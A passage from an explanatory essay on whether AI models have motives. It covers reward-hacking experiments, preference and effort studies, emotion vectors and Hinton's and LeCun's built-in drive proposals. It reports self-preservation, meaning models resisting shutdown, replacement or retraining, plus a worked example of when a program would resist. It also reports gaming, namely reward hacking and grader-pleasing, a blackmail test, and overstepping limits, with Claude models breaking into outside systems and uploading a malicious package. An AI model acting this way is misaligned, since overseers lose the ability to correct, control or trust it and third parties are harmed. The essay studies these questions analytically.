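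They also tried to give the model the same idea in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses in tests. The model then described reward hacking favourably and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores in four training runs were between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. The documents had changed how the model described cheating, but learning to cheat still led to other misbehaviour. When Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical opinions, models that learned to cheat adopted those opinions, so it may be easier to create a new association than to remove an old one.

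The benefit of reframing is uncertain, since another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable improvement in the models it tested. But where reframing does work, it supports Turner's account of reward. The tests and scoring are the same with or without the statement, and the model learns to cheat either way, but the statement changes how it learns to behave elsewhere. Designers therefore can't work out a system's motives just from the rule that assigns its rewards.

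### Why developers still use reward

Developers keep using reward because it has produced very capable systems. Programs trained with it have beaten the best human players at Go, and developers now use it to help turn pretrained networks into models that reason at length and repair software. Reward also lets people teach what they can't define. A doctor can easily tell a clear letter to a patient from a confusing one but would struggle to write a rule that covers every letter, so rating a thousand examples is much more practical. A goal written by hand can also leave out something important.

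Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that ratings often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Suppose the clinic's staff give the booking program 1 point when a patient attends and half a point for each reminder it sends, because they think reminders improve attendance. Since the scores reward reminders in themselves, the program can earn 10 points by sending one patient 20 reminders, even if the patient gets annoyed and never comes.

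In *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation* (2020), the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly accepted that reinforcement learning had been spectacularly successful in games, but argued that a system whose overriding goal is to collect as much reward as possible is a poor model of human motivation. He divides a person's goal into an outcome, a plan for reaching it and an estimate of whether the outcome is worth the effort. These parts affect one another. For example, a thirsty person may choose a nearby tap over a better drink across town.

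People also seem to value a goal differently before and after they commit to it. Someone may put off a tax return for weeks and then, once they start, miss dinner to finish it. O'Reilly's explanation is that the brain chooses goals cautiously because they are hard to abandon. He thinks a realistic model would need something like frustration when it gets stuck and satisfaction when it finishes.

O'Reilly and colleagues built a simulated rat driven partly by reward and punishment. It lives in a maze with meat, water, sugar and vegetables in different places, and on each run it is short of two things, such as water and vitamins. The meat may be rotten and the vegetables bitter. The rat weighs together its needs, the risks and the movements required until it settles on one target, then keeps that goal active while it approaches.

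This criticism applies more to reward as a description of people than to reward as a way to train machines. Training a system on a single reward doesn't have to give it a single goal, just as one salary can lead an employee to develop many skills and loyalties. The criticism applies more directly to an agent that chooses by adding up reward. Such an agent would always gain from another 100 points, whereas one with O'Reilly's kind of goals could book the last patient, recognize that the job was finished and turn to something else.

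## Do today's language models have motives?

*Motivation in AI*, a forum post from the time of GPT-4, concludes that prompts are an AI's only source of motivation. This is partly true. A language model performs no calculations until it receives a prompt, so it has no idle time in which to get bored or start a project. The prompt also supplies most of the goals a model pursues. The same model will try to beat one user at chess and write a love poem for another.

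But prompts leave many choices to the model. If someone asks a friend to choose a restaurant, the request explains why the friend picks one, but not why they prefer the Thai place to the pizzeria. Researchers can similarly offer a model two tasks and ask it to pick one. If it keeps picking the same kind of task, the prompt can't be the whole explanation, and training has probably given the model some preferences.

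An agent can also drift from the goal in its prompt. *Technical Report* (2025) asked language model agents about their goals after long interactions, some of them over 140,000 tokens. The longer an agent had spent on an intermediate goal, the further its stated goal had moved from its original instructions. Its behaviour had usually moved in the same direction, so the agents' accounts of their goals were fairly reliable.

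### Asking models how motivated they are

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and small versions of Llama and Mistral, all from 2024 or early 2025. The ratings covered the whole scale, although one might expect a model trained to be helpful to rate everything highly. Explaining computer code got high ratings, and counting from one to a billion got low ones.

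The ratings were also stable. When the researchers asked about the same task twice, the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.88. For most models, the second rating differed from the first by about 5 points on average, but for Llama it differed by 16.

In separate sessions, the models did the tasks and another language model graded the results. The motivation ratings had a correlation of between 0.33 and 0.41 with the overall grades, depending on how and when the researchers asked for the ratings. Even at 0.41, the ratings account for only about 17% of the variation in grades, and that correlation comes from ratings the models gave afterwards, with their own answers in view.

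Ratings also predicted choices. Nahum and colleagues offered the models 1,500 pairs of tasks, each pair twice, and told them to pick one task and do it. When a model picked the same task both times, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the other. The ratings came from different sessions, so the match wasn't just a result of the model staying consistent with something it had already written.

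These correlations don't show that motivation affects how well a model performs. A model can't count to a billion in one answer, so it will get a poor grade for trying, and it may give the task a low rating for the same reason. The difficulty of the task would then explain both the grade and the rating.

To deal with this, the researchers kept the tasks the same and added a sentence or two at the start of the prompt. Some promised $1,000, threatened punishment or appealed to a higher purpose. Others described the task as meaningless or the model's effort as futile. Discouragement lowered the ratings more than encouragement raised them. It also reliably made the work worse and the answers shorter, while encouragement had mixed effects. In every model except Llama, the threat of losing money worked better than the promise of earning it, much as people tend to mind losses more than they value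 equal gains.

A model's effort therefore changes with how the prompt describes the task. But the futility prompt included the words "there is no point in trying hard", and a model that follows instructions might do less because of them. Doing less would then not show a loss of motivation, just as an employee whose manager says not to spend long on a report may write a short one without losing any enthusiasm for the job.

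Nahum and colleagues also asked 162 people how motivated a typical human or a typical AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with what people expected of humans and at 0.39 with what they expected of AI. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, for example, which none of them could do. This suggests at least some of the ratings repeat what people commonly write about such activities.

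### Preferences between tasks

Choices are better evidence than ratings, especially when they have consequences for the model. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. But these choices were hypothetical, and Wang, Lobanova and colleagues argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) that hypothetical choices may differ from real ones, as they do in people. In their own experiments, 20 models had to start work on whatever they picked. The 20 included GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than the models Nahum and colleagues tested.

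In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Three kinds of task were tedious and three were creative, such as inventing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. The difference was larger in more capable models.

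Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion. But the tedious tasks all had right answers, unlike the creative ones, so a model might instead pick 20 conversions over 40 because it is less likely to make a mistake with fewer.

The models also chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, but the researchers wrote some to resemble what models write when free to choose the subject. Nearly every model chose these "leisure" questions most often, followed by requests to explain a concept. All 20 models tended to pass over requests for product recommendations and ethical judgments. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite type was usually large enough for it to choose the favourite 97% of the time. Models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

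When researchers gave language models free time, 84% of the essays the models wrote were contemplative, often about memory, attention or silence. The models' activities differed more when they had access to a computer and the web. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. The models did all of this in response to a prompt, but the prompt didn't mention astronomy.

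Consistency matters because an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no clear preference among them. Such cycles were rarer in more capable models, partly because some weaker models tended to pick whichever option appeared in a particular position. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest position bias, the trend remained for the Quora-style questions but became too weak to distinguish from chance for a set of professional tasks.

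Wang and colleagues think many of these preferences are accidental, since no company would want a model that avoids boring work. They could not test the networks as they were before post-training, so they can't say where the preferences came from. One plausible source is the huge number of online complaints about boring work, though a preference that came from other people can still be real.

### Choosing without trying harder

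A person who wants something will usually work harder to get it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether this is true of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They first had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different government policies. They used these choices to rank the outcomes, and the ranking predicted 94% of the model's choices in pairs they had held back.

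Then the models entered a writing competition. They wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt stated that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. The outcome was sometimes near the top of the model's own ranking and sometimes near the bottom. Three other language models compared the entries without being told what was at stake.

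| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
| --- | --- |
| A prize the model ranks highly instead of one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to do excellent work | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful prize instead of no prize | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is no different from chance. Widening the gap between the two prizes didn't help, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than no prize. Letting the models reason before writing an essay made no difference either.

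A lack of effect need not mean a lack of preference, since a conscientious translator might do equally good work for a charity and for a tobacco company. But an appeal to do excellent work improved the entries, so the models had not been doing their best. They may also not have believed the sponsor was real, although the harmful prizes did affect their writing. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers probably train models to avoid, so this effect could be a learned reaction to harmful content, more like a habit than a motive.

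Katarina Slama and colleagues found a similar pattern in an earlier 2026 study, which Zhou and Ackerman summarise. Models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did a task. A model's preferences among outcomes therefore seem to influence what it picks and recommends much more than how hard it tries.

### Choosing what to learn

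In most of these experiments, researchers decide what the model can choose between and ask it to choose once. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how 175 people and five models chose goals over a longer period. The players tried to brew six potions, each made by adding two or four ingredients in the right order, and didn't know the recipes at first. After some practice, they had 144 turns in which they could try to make any potion they liked. They then took a surprise test on all six.

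People got no extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes, but most tried a variety of potions and went back over the ones they had solved. On the test, they correctly made 64% of the potions they had practised. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the free turns, mostly by finding an easy recipe and repeating it, but their scores dropped on the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, learned nearly everything. Telling Gemini or GPT-5 to behave like a human participant made little difference, and the newer GPT-5.4 also differed from people when it played the original version on a computer.

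People seem to have been curious about the potions, while GPT-5 behaved more like an agent that only wanted to succeed on each turn, which would still be a motive. But language models also tend to continue patterns, and after 20 turns with the same potion, GPT-5 may just have been continuing the very clear pattern in its prompt. To test this, researchers could secretly change the recipe. If the model soon gave up on that potion and looked for another it could make, it was probably trying to succeed.

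Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout, but much better in a version that kept the same rules and replaced the potions with acrobatic moves. Its low score with the potions may therefore reflect its strategy more than a lack of interest. Arghal and colleagues address this problem by first testing what an agent can do. They then change its surroundings without making the task harder, to see whether it still pursues the goal.

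### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also look for states inside a model that function as motives. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They then averaged the network's activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them an "emotion vector" for each emotion, which is a direction in the network's activity associated with, for example, being desperate or calm.

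The researchers then asked the model to choose one activity from every possible pair of 64. It tended to prefer activities that activated the "blissful" vector and avoid those that activated the "hostile" one, with correlations of 0.71 and −0.74. They then added a vector to the model's activations while it processed some of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score enough for it to win about 77% of contests against one it had previously tied with. Adding "hostile" lowered the score enough that it would win only about 15%.

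The vectors also affected more serious behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes a test in which the model could blackmail someone at a fictional company. Strengthening the "desperate" vector and suppressing the "calm" one raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and doing the opposite reduced it to zero.

One criticism is that the vectors may only reflect which words tend to occur together. A story about a man who loses his job, is left by his wife and faces arrest suggests desperation even if the word never appears. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reproduced the evidence for identifying emotions in such stories using only averages of fixed word vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every context. Identifying an emotion from a network's activity is therefore weak evidence that the network has more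 than word associations.

This criticism doesn't explain why changing the vectors changes what the model does. But adding "blissful" to the network's activity while the model reads about formatting a spreadsheet may work like adding a cheerful adjective to the description. People order more readily from a menu with appetising descriptions, but that doesn't show that the descriptions made them hungry.

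The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross object that emotions do more than this in people. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to run, and these changes last as long as the danger does. They argue that the vectors in Claude affect the output as any other part of the context would, without reorganising how the network works. Sofroniew and colleagues also found no emotional state that persists in the network's activity, although the model can retrieve what it represented earlier in a conversation. This is a good reason not to call the vectors emotions, but a motive doesn't have to reorganise anything, since someone can decide to renew their passport while staying calm.

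*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) looks for preferences more directly. It finds a direction in the activity of each of two openly available networks, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, that predicts which tasks the model will choose. The paper then tests whether the direction works for new tasks, whether its response to a task changes when the model's evaluation of that task changes, and whether pushing the network along it alters the model's choices. It concludes that the direction represents how the model evaluates a task. This is closer to a motive than an emotion vector is, because it is specifically about the options the model is choosing between.

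### Three readings of the evidence

Interpretationists, such as the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has desires if attributing them is the best way to explain what it does. The system's internal workings don't directly matter. This makes it easy to attribute desires to a coding agent, which tries again when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem for this view is instability. Small changes to the wording of a prompt can change what a model does, which makes it hard to interpret its behaviour as different ways of pursuing one goal.

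They suggest two possible replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own desires, so that the chess player and the poet are different agents. Or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains why the model behaves differently in different conversations. Researchers can test the second reply, since a model that wants to please the user should change its behaviour when it learns that the user wants something else.

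Interpretationists would have to stop attributing a desire if doing so didn't help to predict behaviour. For example, if a model in Zhou and Ackerman's study wanted to save the lives it ranked highly, it should have written better essays when those lives were at stake. It didn't, so there is little reason to attribute that desire to it, at least as something that affects its writing.

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, require an internal state that represents the outcome and plays the right part in producing action. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but they leave open whether these guide action reliably enough to count as beliefs and desires. They expect this question to become easier, because researchers can examine every part of a network, which nobody can do with a brain. The steering experiments support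 the idea that some internal states help produce preferences. This idea would be less plausible if the same states had no effect once the model had to carry out the task, or if they worked with only one phrasing of the question.

Sceptics think that models only reproduce how people talk about motivation. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that training with human ratings teaches a model to act as if it had preferences without giving it any internal state like a desire. In their view, a language model only calculates which words are likely to come next. The animal shelter result fits this view well. But describing the calculation doesn't rule out desires in a model, any more than describing the signals between brain cells rules out desires in people.

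The sceptics' view would be hard to defend if a model pursued an outcome in a way that human talk about motivation couldn't explain. The experiment with OpenAI's o3 described earlier comes close. Both copies of the model had learned from the same human writing, yet each tended to keep or break its promise depending on what it had read about its grader. A sceptic could say that the model was still just continuing text, but then it is unclear what behaviour could be evidence against the view.

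### One word for several processes

All three readings can suggest that a model either has motivation or lacks it. Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, argue that this is a mistake even for people. Psychologists often say that people explore and practise because they have a "need for competence". Murayama and Jach object that this treats motivation as a black box, because it doesn't explain what the need is or how it produces behaviour.

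A simple system could seem to have a need for competence although no part of it represents such a need. The system notices a gap in its knowledge, estimates how rewarding it would be to fill the gap, and looks for the information if the estimate is high enough. Finding the information is rewarding, which makes the system more likely to look for that kind of information again. The information also reveals new gaps, as when someone who reads about the Roman army starts to wonder how Rome paid for it, so the system would keep learning for a long time.

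Murayama and Jach would keep the word "motivation", which is useful for predicting what people will do. They accept that even their own system has something like a motive to seek rewarding information. But they argue that the word can cover several processes, so different ways of measuring "motivation" may give different results.

The processes that produce a language model's ratings, choices and effort are probably at least partly separate, so evidence about one may reveal little about the others. Zhou and Ackerman found preferences that predicted choices extremely well but had no effect on effort. Nahum and colleagues found that encouragement raised a model's ratings without reliably improving its work. They nevertheless conclude that motivation is a single, coherent thing that organises a model's behaviour, because ratings, choices and effort tend to go together.

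### Which tests have researchers run?

A motive should respond to new beliefs about what an action will achieve and to changes in how much the outcome is worth. Researchers have tested the response to beliefs more thoroughly than the response to value.

| What changed | Experiment | Result | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs about what the grader rewards | The o3 experiment with invented documents | Behaviour followed the grader's supposed wishes, more so later in training | One training run, mostly short tasks |
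| Beliefs about whether effort helps | Nahum and colleagues | Less effort and worse work | The prompt also discouraged effort directly |
| Value of the prize | Zhou and Ackerman | No change in quality | The models may not have believed in the prize |
| Activity inside the network | Sofroniew and colleagues | Preferences shifted as expected | The model only stated its choices |

Some current models very probably have motives under the broad definition. The clearest case is the motive to satisfy a grader, because it changes with the model's beliefs and affects what the model does. Coding agents also pursue the tasks in their prompts flexibly enough to count, even though someone else chose those tasks and the goal may disappear when the session ends. Preferences for creative work or abstract questions are good candidates, but they could be habits. There is much less reason to think models want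 the distant outcomes they rank highly, such as saving particular people's lives.

Zhou and Ackerman's competition is the closest thing so far to the devaluation test, but it compares two prizes from the start, whereas the food in the rat experiments lost its value after the rat had learned to work for it. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test of a language model.

Researchers could combine the tasks that Wang and colleagues used with the earlier idea of leaving a note in the model's files. One copy of a model that usually picks metaphors over temperature conversions would read that the client deletes all the metaphors unread. A second copy would read a similar note about the conversions, just as Adams and Dickinson gave some of their rats an aversion to the food they hadn't worked for. If the first copy switched to conversions and the second kept picking metaphors, the model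 had been choosing metaphors partly because someone would use them. If both copies kept picking metaphors, the preference might be a habit, or the model might like writing them even if nobody reads them. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change the writing task itself, for instance by making the metaphors as repetitive as the conversions.

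## Can designers settle an AI's drives in advance?

Some language models avoid dull work, or break a promise when they think a grader would approve, though no company set out to build them that way. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, think developers should choose an AI's most important drives deliberately and build them in. Hinton fears that AI could wipe out humanity and LeCun doesn't, but both have compared the drives they propose to animal instincts.

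### Maternal instincts

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton proposed that developers give AI "maternal instincts". As Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, he expects any intelligent agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, and he doubts that people can keep such an agent submissive once it is much more intelligent than they are. He chose maternal instincts because a baby and its mother are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. According to Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton said it wasn't clear to him how to give AI such instincts technically.

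Geoffrey Hinton told a Toronto audience in 2026 that people need to make AIs "care more about us than they do about themselves" (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*). That October, he questioned whether a protective drive could last in systems that can change their own code (EconoTimes, *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*).

Hinton wants AI to use its intelligence to protect people, as a mother does when she takes her child's temperature, tries one medicine and phones the doctor if it doesn't work. That requires a motive, in this case a final goal that developers build in. "Instinct" is a misleading word for this. The greylag goose has something like a maternal instinct, and it leads her to retrieve beer cans as well as eggs. A machine with an instinct of that kind might rush to help a crying doll and ignore a person who was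 quietly having a stroke.

How long a protective drive would last also depends on whether it is a final goal or a reflex. If a system that can rewrite itself has people's welfare among its final goals, it has a reason to keep that goal, just as most parents would refuse a pill that helped them sleep but made them indifferent to their children. Hinton said much the same in 2025. If the protective behaviour is only a reflex in a system with other goals, the system has a reason to remove it whenever it gets in the way, much as someone who has to fly for work might get treatment for a fear of flying. Even a system with a reason to keep its goals could damage them by accident while changing something else.

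A baby's control over its mother is also limited. Crying may get it food, but it can't stop her from putting the baby to bed. Parents often overrule small children for their own good, and an AI that cared for people in this way might keep them safe but leave them few decisions. This may be why the idea troubles Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who co-founded World Labs. Egan quotes her saying that Hinton's idea is "the wrong way to frame it" and calling for AI that preserves "human dignity and human agency".

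The philosopher Paul Thagard doubts that a machine could have maternal instincts. *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) summarises his argument that these instincts depend in humans on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. At best a machine could simulate caring, which wouldn't guarantee how it will behave when its incentives change.

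The biological part of the objection shows that a computer can't care in the way a human mother does, but it leaves open whether something else could make a machine protect people reliably. The part about incentives is more worrying, but it has little to do with biology. A nurse can have all the right hormones and still be kind only when a supervisor is watching, so patients can't rely on her. Safety depends on whether the protective behaviour continues when it no longer brings any reward, and researchers can test that. Human biology doesn't guarantee care either, and Boran adds that critics question the idea of a maternal instinct because it fits the varied realities of pregnancy, birth and caregiving so badly.

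### LeCun's hardwired objectives

*Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, by midian182, quotes LeCun's LinkedIn response to Hinton, in which he calls the proposal "a simplified version" of what he had been recommending for years. LeCun would design AI so that it can act only to complete the objectives people give it, within built-in limits that he calls guardrails. The two most important are submission to humans and empathy, and there would also be many simpler ones, such as not running people over. He described all these guardrails as the AI equivalent of "instinct or drives".

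LeCun and Hinton do not fully agree. Hinton thinks that trying to keep AI submissive won't work, while LeCun wrote in an earlier post, quoted by Futurism, that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". LeCun's two main guardrails could conflict, for instance if someone ordered the AI to hurt another person.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) explains how his design would choose what to do:

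1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model, which has learned how things tend to happen largely by observation, predicts what the actions would lead to.
4. A cost module turns each predicted state into a single number, the agent's "discomfort". One part of this module, the intrinsic cost, is fixed. It covers immediate problems such as damage to the agent or a broken rule. The other part, the critic, learns to predict the intrinsic cost further ahead.
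5. The actor adjusts the sequence until the predicted cost is as low as it can make it, carries out the first action and starts again.

In a simplified form, the agent looks for the actions a₁, a₂, … that minimise

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ)

where C is the cost and each state s follows from the previous state and the action taken there, according to the world model. The agent doesn't have to try plans at random. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, which means the agent can calculate how a small change in the plan would change the cost.

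Most of LeCun's guardrails would be drives rather than instincts, because they don't specify which actions to take. Suppose the clinic program has drives like these and its disk fills up with patient records. Its designers have set a penalty of 1 for each booking it delays and 10 for each patient file it deletes.

| Plan | Bookings delayed | Patient files deleted | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
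| Delete the 300 oldest files | 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Ask for a bigger disk and wait | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Shrink every scanned record until nobody can read it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the program considers only the first two plans, the guardrail works very well, and the program requests a bigger disk without a rule telling it to. But a better planner is more likely to find the third plan, which ruins the records without deleting any files and so incurs no penalty.

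The designers could forbid deletion completely instead of penalizing it. But a fixed rule, like Yudkowsky's retaliation instinct, ignores context. The program couldn't delete a patient's file even if the patient asked the clinic to delete it and had a legal right to its removal.

### Where would an instinct go in a language model?

Developers of language models also minimise a number, the network's prediction error, but they do it during pretraining, before anyone uses the model. The finished network turns text into more text, and it has no component built to score possible futures against a fixed objective. In LeCun's design, the optimisation happens when the system is used instead of during training, according to *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on a lecture he gave in 2023.

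In the Shaastra interview *The future of AI is not LLMs*, LeCun complains that deep learning has replaced searching for a good plan with "computation with a fixed number of layers". That is less true of models that reason at length before answering, since they can write out several plans and compare them. But they compare them using standards learned in training, which aren't written down anywhere a developer could edit them.

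A language model has no obvious place to wire in a maternal instinct. Developers can put an instruction in the prompt, but other text may lead the model to ignore it. They can have a separate program block dangerous answers, which is hardwired but works like a reflex and doesn't affect what the model is trying to do. They can push the network's activity in a chosen direction, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with emotion vectors, if they can find the right direction. Or they can train the model to behave protectively, which may produce a motive to protect people, a habit of sounding protective, or a motive to please whoever is grading it.

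LeCun's solution is to build something other than a language model. According to Brown University's (2026) report on a lecture he gave there, he called the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS", and his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop his approach. But the most capable AI systems today are still language models, so for now his guardrails are a proposal for a different kind of machine.

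### Can anyone write the code for kindness?

Even in LeCun's design, some drives are much easier to build than others. An engineer can easily build a drive to keep the battery charged by connecting a battery sensor to the cost module. A drive to keep people happy is harder to build because no sensor detects whether a person is happy.

Steven Byrnes, whose theory of innate drives in the brain resembles LeCun's design in many ways, makes this point in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He notes that LeCun's 2022 paper on the design covers kindness in a few phrases, such as giving the agent a good feeling when it perceives joy in nearby humans. Byrnes tries to work out what an engineer would have to do, but admits that LeCun may have had something else in mind.

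In his version, people watch video from a robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is joyful, is praising the robot or is in pain. Engineers combine the ratings into one score, in which pain counts negatively, and train a network to predict the score from the video. They then freeze the network and put it in the cost module. The drive is now hardwired, but it was learned from examples and keeps any mistakes the network had when it was frozen.

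Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people into beds and gives them a constant supply of heroin. They are delirious with joy, keep thanking the robot and feel no pain, so the network, whose training included nothing like this, might give the scene a perfect score. The critic has a similar problem, because it has to estimate the cost of plans unlike any the robot has carried out.

The robot's planner searches for whatever scores best, so it will tend to find places where the score is wrong. This makes errors like these matter more than if the robot came across them only by chance. In a milder example, the robot discovers that films of happy people also satisfy the drive. It starts making its own films and finds that certain strange textures raise the score further. It might then have a reason to stop anyone from switching the film off.

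Byrnes thinks a solution is possible, because most people have drives that make them care about others, and some mechanism in the brain must produce those drives. But he objects that nobody knows what the mechanism is, and he thinks researchers should find out before they build a powerful agent that depends on it. This objection is more damaging than Thagard's, because it would apply even if a computer could have every drive a human has.

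### Could an AI try to survive without a survival instinct?

The drives that designers choose may not be the only ones the system ends up with. LeCun has long argued that people worry too much about one such drive, the desire to dominate others. In the subtitle of *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), he argues that AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct to produce that desire.

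Yudkowsky had made a related claim in *Creating Friendly AI*, that people expect any mind to be selfish because every mind they have met is a product of evolution, which favoured individuals who looked after their own interests. He thought a mind could work perfectly well without this evolved selfishness. For example, a program with the goal of getting patients seen on time would have no natural selfishness to suppress, because that goal doesn't include the program itself. It would treat itself like any other piece of clinic equipment.

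But Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI with almost any goal would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goals, unless its designers took steps to prevent this. Even a robot built only to play chess might resist being turned off, because it can't win games while it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2012. Byrnes quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". A robot that pursues the coffee and understands what would stop it has a reason to protect itself, even if it doesn't fear death or care about coffee in Boden's sense.

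LeCun's point about evolution therefore answers the worry that AI will have an animal's instinct for survival, but not the worry that survival will be useful to it. The two would lead to different behaviour. Suppose the clinics plan to switch their program off. Let *p* be the probability that patients get seen on time if the program stays on, *q* the probability if it is switched off, and *c* the cost to its goal of resisting, for instance because the staff would stop trusting it. A program that values survival only as a subgoal has reason to resist when

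p − q > c

If the designers have also given the AI a built-in desire to stay on, worth *v*, it has reason to resist when p − q + v > c. The table uses invented numbers, with *c* at 0.2 and *v* at 0.5.

| What happens after the shutdown | p − q | Survival only as a subgoal | With a built-in desire to stay on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody takes over the bookings | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 | Resists | Resists |
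| A better program takes over | 0.95 − 0.99 = −0.04 | Accepts | Resists |
| The clinics close and there are no patients | 0 | Accepts | Resists |

A survival instinct in the strict sense would be cruder than either. It might respond to the words "shut down" in a film script but not to a technician unplugging the server. A survival subgoal disappears when the reason for it does, and the program might even sacrifice itself if that got more patients seen. But while the reason lasts, a subgoal can be more dangerous than an instinct, because the program can use everything it knows to achieve it, including the fact that people are less likely to switch off a program that seems cooperative.

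The same reasoning applies to goals. Suppose the clinics decide to keep the program but retrain it to minimise staff overtime. The program would survive, but it can predict that patients would wait longer once it stopped trying to shorten waiting times, so the retraining is a mistake by the standard of its present goal. Bostrom thought that keeping its final goals was in a sense more basic to an agent than survival, since it could accept being replaced by a successor with the same goals.

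LeCun's paper suggests giving an agent the equivalent of hunger, pain and curiosity, but these drives could encourage it to manipulate people or escape their control. Byrnes points out that people might decide not to charge an agent that has a drive to keep its battery charged. To guard against this, the agent could try to charm them, or arrange things so that it no longer needed their permission. Pain and curiosity raise the same difficulty, since people might hurt the agent or fail to give it anything new to explore.

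Designers could leave out most of these drives, but Byrnes notes that even a useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, can make power attractive to an agent. They could also treat the agent well so that it never has a reason to rebel. Byrnes replies that sociopaths feel hunger and pain too, but treating them kindly doesn't make them kind, and they may cooperate only as long as it is useful to them.

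The argument from subgoals applies best to an agent with a long-term goal, an understanding of what threatens that goal and a realistic way to prevent it. A chess program that can act only on the board can't defend its power supply. A language model whose goal is to finish a short email has little to gain from still running tomorrow. And if a system is trying to do what its operators want, their decision to switch it off changes what it should do.

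Drives can also appear without evolution or planning. Language models learn mostly from text written by people, who generally want to stay alive, so a model can pick up the way people talk and act when threatened. Selection could also work on finished products. If a company keeps a chatbot running because its users would be upset to lose it, chatbots that make people fond of them will tend to last longer, even if none of them represents that as a goal.

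### What models did in 2025 and 2026

In tests, models have sometimes resisted shutdown, replacement or retraining. Omohundro would have predicted this, but it doesn't confirm his explanation, because a model trained on thousands of stories about rebellious computers may be imitating them. The second row of the table suggests a test. If a model stops resisting when it learns that its successor will do the same job better, survival was probably a subgoal. A model that keeps resisting may value survival for its own sake or be imitating the stories.

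Some of the most serious incidents so far had no obvious connection to survival. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

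Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, although Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own product, and it has agreed to let METR investigate independently, with access to employees and more of the transcripts.

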